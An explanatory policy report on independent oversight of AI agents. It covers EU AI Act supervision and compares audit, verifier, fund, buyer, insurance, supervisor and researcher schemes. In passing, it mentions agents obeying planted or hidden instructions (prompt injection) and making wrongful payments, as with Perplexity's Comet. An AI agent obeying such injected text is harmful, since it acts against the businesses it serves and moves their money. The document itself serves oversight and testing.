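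In the EU, a product developer's rights and duties depend heavily on whether its agent is "high-risk", a category for uses such as recruitment. An agent that pays supplier invoices probably isn't high-risk. The table compares these two kinds of agent with one whose maker also trained the model.

| | Invoice agent, rented model | Recruitment agent, rented model | Agent from the model's own developer |
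|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises the product? | A national authority | A national authority | The AI Office, with exceptions |
| What must the model developer tell the product developer? | The general description | The same, plus what a written agreement specifies | They are the same company |
| Can the product's supervisor get information about the model? | The 30-day procedure doesn't apply | Yes, from the AI Office within 30 days | The AI Office supervises both |

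The written agreement gives the maker of a recruitment agent some of the bargaining power that the software company lacks. Suppliers of parts for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on the necessary information, capabilities and technical access. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that the purpose is to let the provider fully meet its own obligations. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* explicitly lists AI models among those parts. A recruitment company could use this rule to ask for test results by subgroup or for access to run its own tests.

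Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, a national authority that can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model can use the 30-day procedure to ask the AI Office to obtain it. The same article, as amended in 2026, gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most products whose maker also developed the model. One regulator can therefore trace a failure in ChatGPT Agent from the product back to the model, whereas both the companies and their two regulators have to cooperate when an agent runs on another company's model.

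Some high-risk systems also need an outside assessment before they go on sale. Where the AI Office is responsible, it has to delegate the assessment to an approved testing body, and the product's provider pays. This is the closest the Act comes to an independent evaluation of a finished agent, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendments postponed the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Even then, the requirement wouldn't cover the invoice agent, so a wholesaler that wants an independent test has to ask for one in its contract.

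## Who else could organise and pay for this oversight?

Even if the wholesaler gets an independent test written into its contract, somebody has to carry it out, and the software company can't make its model's developer take part. Several proposals would give the job of testing to private examiners, insurers, groups of buyers or volunteers.

| Design | Who picks the examiner? | Who pays? | What happens after a bad result? |
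|---|---|---|---|
| Audits with graded levels | The model developer | Usually the model developer | The board gets the full report and the public a summary |
| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from a government-approved list | The developer | The developer gets no certificate or legal benefit |
| Shared fund | The fund | AI companies jointly, perhaps with donors | Not settled |
| Large buyers | The buyers | The buyers | They refuse to buy or end the contract |
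| Agent certification with insurance | The product developer picks the auditor, and the certifier runs the tests | The product developer | The product developer gets no certificate or insurance |
| Financial supervisors | The supervisors | The supplier, through fees | Supervisors recommend changes and can eventually restrict banks' use |
| Protected researchers | The researchers themselves | Universities, donors or bug bounties | They report the flaw to the companies affected |

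### Audits that state how certain they are

Brundage and colleagues want each audit of a leading developer to carry an AI Assurance Level from 1 to 4, so that readers can tell whether a favourable opinion rests on the developer's word or on a check of its records. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all companies whose models are no more than a year behind the state of the art. Level 2 is a near-term goal for the leading companies. Its auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine more of the company. Levels 3 and 4 need further research.

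A higher level isn't always more useful to the maker of the invoice agent. At the lower levels, auditors report mainly on a particular system's properties, while at the higher ones they also examine security, hardware and management. A Level 2 report could therefore cover the developer's handling of security alerts in detail and leave out planted instructions. But Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover unintended behaviour, including errors that harm users' property or third parties. A payment to the wrong account would count, although it is far too small a harm to fall under the EU's Code of Practice.

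The developer would usually choose and pay its auditor, which Brundage and colleagues recognise as a problem. They propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

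There may not be enough skilled people for this oversight. Policy guidelines described in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) call for experts in fields from privacy and mental health to cybersecurity and physical safety. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, the UK government's technology department, lists skills among the market's main challenges. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes existing work as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Brundage and colleagues propose letting specialist firms form consortia, accrediting auditors by specialty and automating tests where possible.

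The shortage of testers is less serious for models than for products. Suppose each test takes two people 20 working days, and each person works 220 days a year. If three developers each release a major model every 110 calendar days, two people could test all ten or so releases in a year. Testing 1,000 agent products once a year would take about 180 people. The test length and the number of products are invented, and auditing a whole company would take a larger team. But products far outnumber models, so product testers will have to rely more on automation.

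### Licensed verifiers

Fathom, a non-profit that takes no corporate donations, promotes a design in which the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations to check for them. AI companies volunteer for the check and in return get a mark of trust and more legal certainty, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. For payment agents, a government might set a maximum rate of wrongful payments and let the licensed organisations compete to find the best way to measure it. Supporters argue that specialists can update a test much faster than a legislature can update a law.

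Two states have adopted versions of this. Connecticut will run a pilot from July 2027 in which up to five verifiers check AI systems against benchmarks that include protection from injury, property damage and privacy violations (ArentFox Schiff, *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5*). California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law creates a voluntary framework for assessing both AI systems and models, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. A companion law sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports.

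According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers.

The weakness of these schemes is that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares the verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies had government approval, but banks paid them to rate packages of loans and could go to another agency if one hesitated to give the top rating. Scholl adds that some buyers of AI may prefer a lenient verifier, because much of the harm would fall on other people.

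A developer can gain by shopping around for a verifier even if every verifier is honest. Suppose each of five verifiers has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw, independently of the others. If a developer's model has such a flaw, consulting all five privately gives it a 67% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8⁵), which it can publish without mentioning the failures. If it had to disclose every engagement, buyers would see the failures as well. If the government assigned one verifier at random, the chance of a pass would be 20%.

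Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition that is meant to improve the tests. But verifiers could still compete on accuracy if the licensing body planted known faults in trial systems and assigned more work to the verifiers that found the most.

The legal benefit is also controversial. According to The Dispatch, the first version of SB 813 shielded developers from all tort claims (lawsuits over harm other than breach of contract) if they met a licensed body's standards. *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, sets out the argument for such a shield, which is that a company will be more open about its practices if what it reveals can't lead to a lawsuit.

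That could help an auditor but hurt the timber merchant. If the verifier missed a flaw and the agent then paid the wrong account, the merchant would bear the loss for a mistake by companies it had never dealt with. McNerney's summary of California's enacted law lists no shield. Connecticut chose a compromise: certification helps a company in court but doesn't fully protect it. Companies keep some of the incentive to take part, and an injured person can still argue that the verifier was wrong.

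### A fund modelled on boiler inspection

After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the TÜVs, technical inspection associations that now also check cars and medical devices. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a similar institution for AI models.

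The leading AI companies would each pay a fixed share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest 0.05%, or about $10–50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set the requirements for assessors, choose them and pay them. No assessor could work with the same company indefinitely. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

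Six companies paying $10 million each would provide $60 million, enough for 1,000 tests at $60,000 each. The plan covers only general-purpose models, but a fund of that size could also pay for tests of some of the products built on them.

A common fund could still fall under the influence of the companies that pay for it. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to bring the founders together and provide the first money. To limit the companies' influence, they propose that an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from civil society. The fixed contribution would also prevent a company from quietly reducing its payment after a bad report, though the company could still leave if the scheme were voluntary.

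Pooling the money also doesn't solve the problem of access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". An evaluator paid by the fund would have the same worry unless the companies had promised access to any evaluator it chose. A government could make both payment and access compulsory. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants governments to contribute as well. The federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one body to accredit and fund evaluators.

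Koivula and Tlaie don't say what should happen to a model that fails. In the long run, they expect pressure to come from liability law and from insurers that charge less for well-tested models.

### What large buyers can demand

Buyers can refuse to pay for an agent that fails, without waiting for a new law. A hospital group or a government department could require the right to test an agent before buying it, notice of any change of model, and a maximum failure rate on the buyer's own test cases. The buyer could also require the product developer to seek the same rights from the model developer. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits in their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence.

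Buyers could also test together. Banks offer a precedent, because EU rules on outsourcing let several of them audit a shared technology supplier jointly.

Sharing the cost doesn't necessarily give small companies more leverage over model developers. Many organisations have trouble getting the information they need from these developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (2025). Even 40 small software companies together may account for only a tiny part of a developer's sales, so the developer could refuse them and lose little revenue.

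Small companies can improve their position in two ways. They can build products that run on several models, so that a model developer that won't answer questions risks losing their business. Having to test the agent again with each new model weakens this threat. Small companies can also benefit from a large buyer's work if that buyer publishes its results or requires the developer to share them with other customers.

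Buyers mostly look after their own interests, though. The wholesaler wants to avoid losing money, so it will pay for a test of whether the agent makes wrongful payments. It has less reason to pay for a test of whether the agent leaks the timber merchant's bank details, because a leak would mainly harm the merchant.

### Certifying and insuring agents

An insurer has a financial reason to want accurate tests, because it pays for the faults they miss. AI Frontiers points out that Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed to know which electrical equipment was likely to start fires.

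The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, is trying something similar with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents launched in 2025. It has more than 50 requirements, which cover risks such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, describes how it works:

1. The product developer decides which agent to certify and chooses an auditor from those AIUC has accredited.
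2. The auditor collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests.
3. AIUC issues the certificate, which makes the agent eligible for insurance that AIUC sells.
4. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns each year.

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to get insurance this way. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and that the policy covers what the company's voice agents do for its customers. UiPath and Intercom were also early adopters, according to LRQA, an AIUC-1 partner. Since June 2026, certified companies have been able to show the AIUC-1 mark in a public registry of cloud and AI providers run by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026).

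This is closer to what the wholesaler needs than most of the other designs, because AIUC tests the agent itself. But the product developer decides what counts as "the agent" and which tools and data the audit covers, so the certificate could apply to a version that reads invoices but can't make payments. Zeltser advises buyers to check which model versions the auditor examined and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

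AIUC also has conflicts of interest. It writes the rules, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The auditors compete for repeat business, so product developers can shop around for an auditor here too. AIUC's first accredited auditor was Schellman, whose chief executive criticised the White House accord for having no rules on conflicts of interest. Fortune (2025) reports that a co-founder of Anthropic invested in AIUC's $15 million seed round. Some of the agents AIUC certifies may run on Anthropic's models.

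AIUC's founders reply that the insurance keeps them honest, because AIUC would lose money if it certified a dangerous agent. That is a better safeguard than rating agencies had, but how well it works depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. If larger insurers carry most of the risk, they have more reason than AIUC to insist on strict tests.

Insurers also have a reason to examine the model. Suppose one insurer covers 1,000 wholesalers whose agents all run on the same model, and each wholesaler loses €490 a year on average. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer can expect to pay about €490,000 each year. But the same average could come from a 1% chance each year that a new attack succeeds against the model and costs every wholesaler €49,000. The insurer would then pay nothing in most years and €49 million in a bad one.

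An insurer facing such a bill could afford a thorough test of the model, which none of its customers could afford alone. It could also refuse to cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and want AI companies that sell to governments to have explicit cover. Two of the paper's contributors work for AIUC, which would benefit from such a rule. AI Frontiers goes further, proposing to make liability insurance compulsory for AI developers so that insurers' own money would depend on the assessment.

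### Financial supervisors

Banks already depend on a few technology suppliers that no single bank can inspect properly. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, the three European financial supervisory authorities designate the suppliers that are critical to the financial sector. The authorities inspect these suppliers, recommend changes and charge them for the oversight. If a supplier ignores the recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks stop using the service.

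The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three also train AI models, but the list did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. The authorities update the list every year. In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical. The UK regime also took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers.

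These regimes concern operational resilience, such as whether a supplier can prevent cyberattacks and recover from an outage. A model developer could satisfy a supervisor on those points without the supervisor learning how often the model follows planted instructions. The supervisor could reasonably add a test for this, because one successful attack might affect many banks at once. Supervisors also have bargaining power that small companies lack. But their powers exist to protect the financial system, so a furniture wholesaler would benefit only if the supervisor published its findings or the developer fixed the model for everyone.

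### Researchers who find flaws

Some of the most useful information about agents comes from people nobody appointed, such as the security researchers who reported weaknesses in Perplexity's Comet browser. Planting a hostile instruction may break a company's terms of use, even if the researchers only want to report the flaw, and the company could then close their accounts or take legal action.

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major model developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and that company policies often discouraged it. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues want a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people for doing such research in good faith. An attacker caught with stolen payment data might then claim to be a researcher, so Brundage and colleagues would protect only those who follow established practice.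 For the invoice agent, that could mean using test accounts and invented suppliers, and stopping once the flaw is clear.

Researchers also need somewhere to send their reports. Software security has established reporting channels and bug bounties, but general-purpose AI had nothing comparable in 2024, when Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* described a workshop on the subject. If a researcher found that the invoice agent obeys hidden text, a shared channel could pass the report to the model developer and to every other company that builds on the model.

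This would help small companies most, because it costs them little and requires no bargaining power. But it can't replace a planned evaluation, because researchers choose what interests them and may never look at an agent that only a few hundred wholesalers can log into.

### Which designs cover both the model and the agent?

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, has published eight factors that it considers necessary for outside assessment to work. CDT is particularly concerned about what happens after a test. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Miranda Bogen of CDT wants measurement standards, a way to tell the relevant outsiders about failures, a duty to fix them and clear responsibilities.

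The scope of the assessment also matters. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law on audits of hiring software, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The table applies these concerns to each design.

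| Design | Does it cover the model? | Does it cover the finished agent? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits with graded levels | Yes | Only the model developer's own agents | Nothing obliges the developer to make repairs |
| Licensed verifiers | Yes | Yes, if the government sets standards for it | The developer may choose a lenient verifier |
| Shared fund | Yes | Not as proposed | No agreed response to a failure |
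| Large buyers | Yes, as far as their access allows | Yes | Other customers may never see the results |
| AIUC-1 | Only as part of the agent | Yes | The product developer sets the scope |
| Financial supervisors | Only if they designate its supplier and test it | Only indirectly, through the banks that use it | The focus is on resilience |
| Protected researchers | Yes, mostly from outside | Yes, if they can get access | Nobody has to examine a particular product |

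Licensed verifiers and large buyers could most easily examine both the model and the agent built on it. California's framework covers models and systems, so one verifier could run the same attacks on the bare model and on the invoice agent. AIUC could do this too if it added a test of the bare model to its quarterly checks. Tests of a whole system are harder to interpret, however. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a model to a system brings in many more sources of variation. An examiner would need to repeat a test more times on the agent than on the model to measure a difference equally well.

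Buyers and insurers can most easily make a company fix a failure, because they can withhold money until it does. They are less able to inform outsiders, since a contract may keep the results confidential. Protected researchers can publish a flaw but can't make anyone repair it. A buyer could help outsiders learn about serious failures by requiring the product developer to report them through a shared channel.

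Making assessments compulsory would help with only some of these problems. Bauer-Kahan argues that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from running tests just for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy, who co-wrote the CDT paper, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when they are only trying to comply with a law. A law could make a developer accept an examiner and report failures, but the examiner would still need the freedom to look for problems the law hadn't anticipated.

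The cost of compliance could also keep small companies out of the market. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that the CDT paper warns of "regulatory moats". If every invoice agent needed a €60,000 assessment, a company with 20 customers would have to recover €3,000 from each, while one with 2,000 would need only €30. A shared fund could pay for the small company's assessment, or the rules could require less testing of agents that can't move much money.
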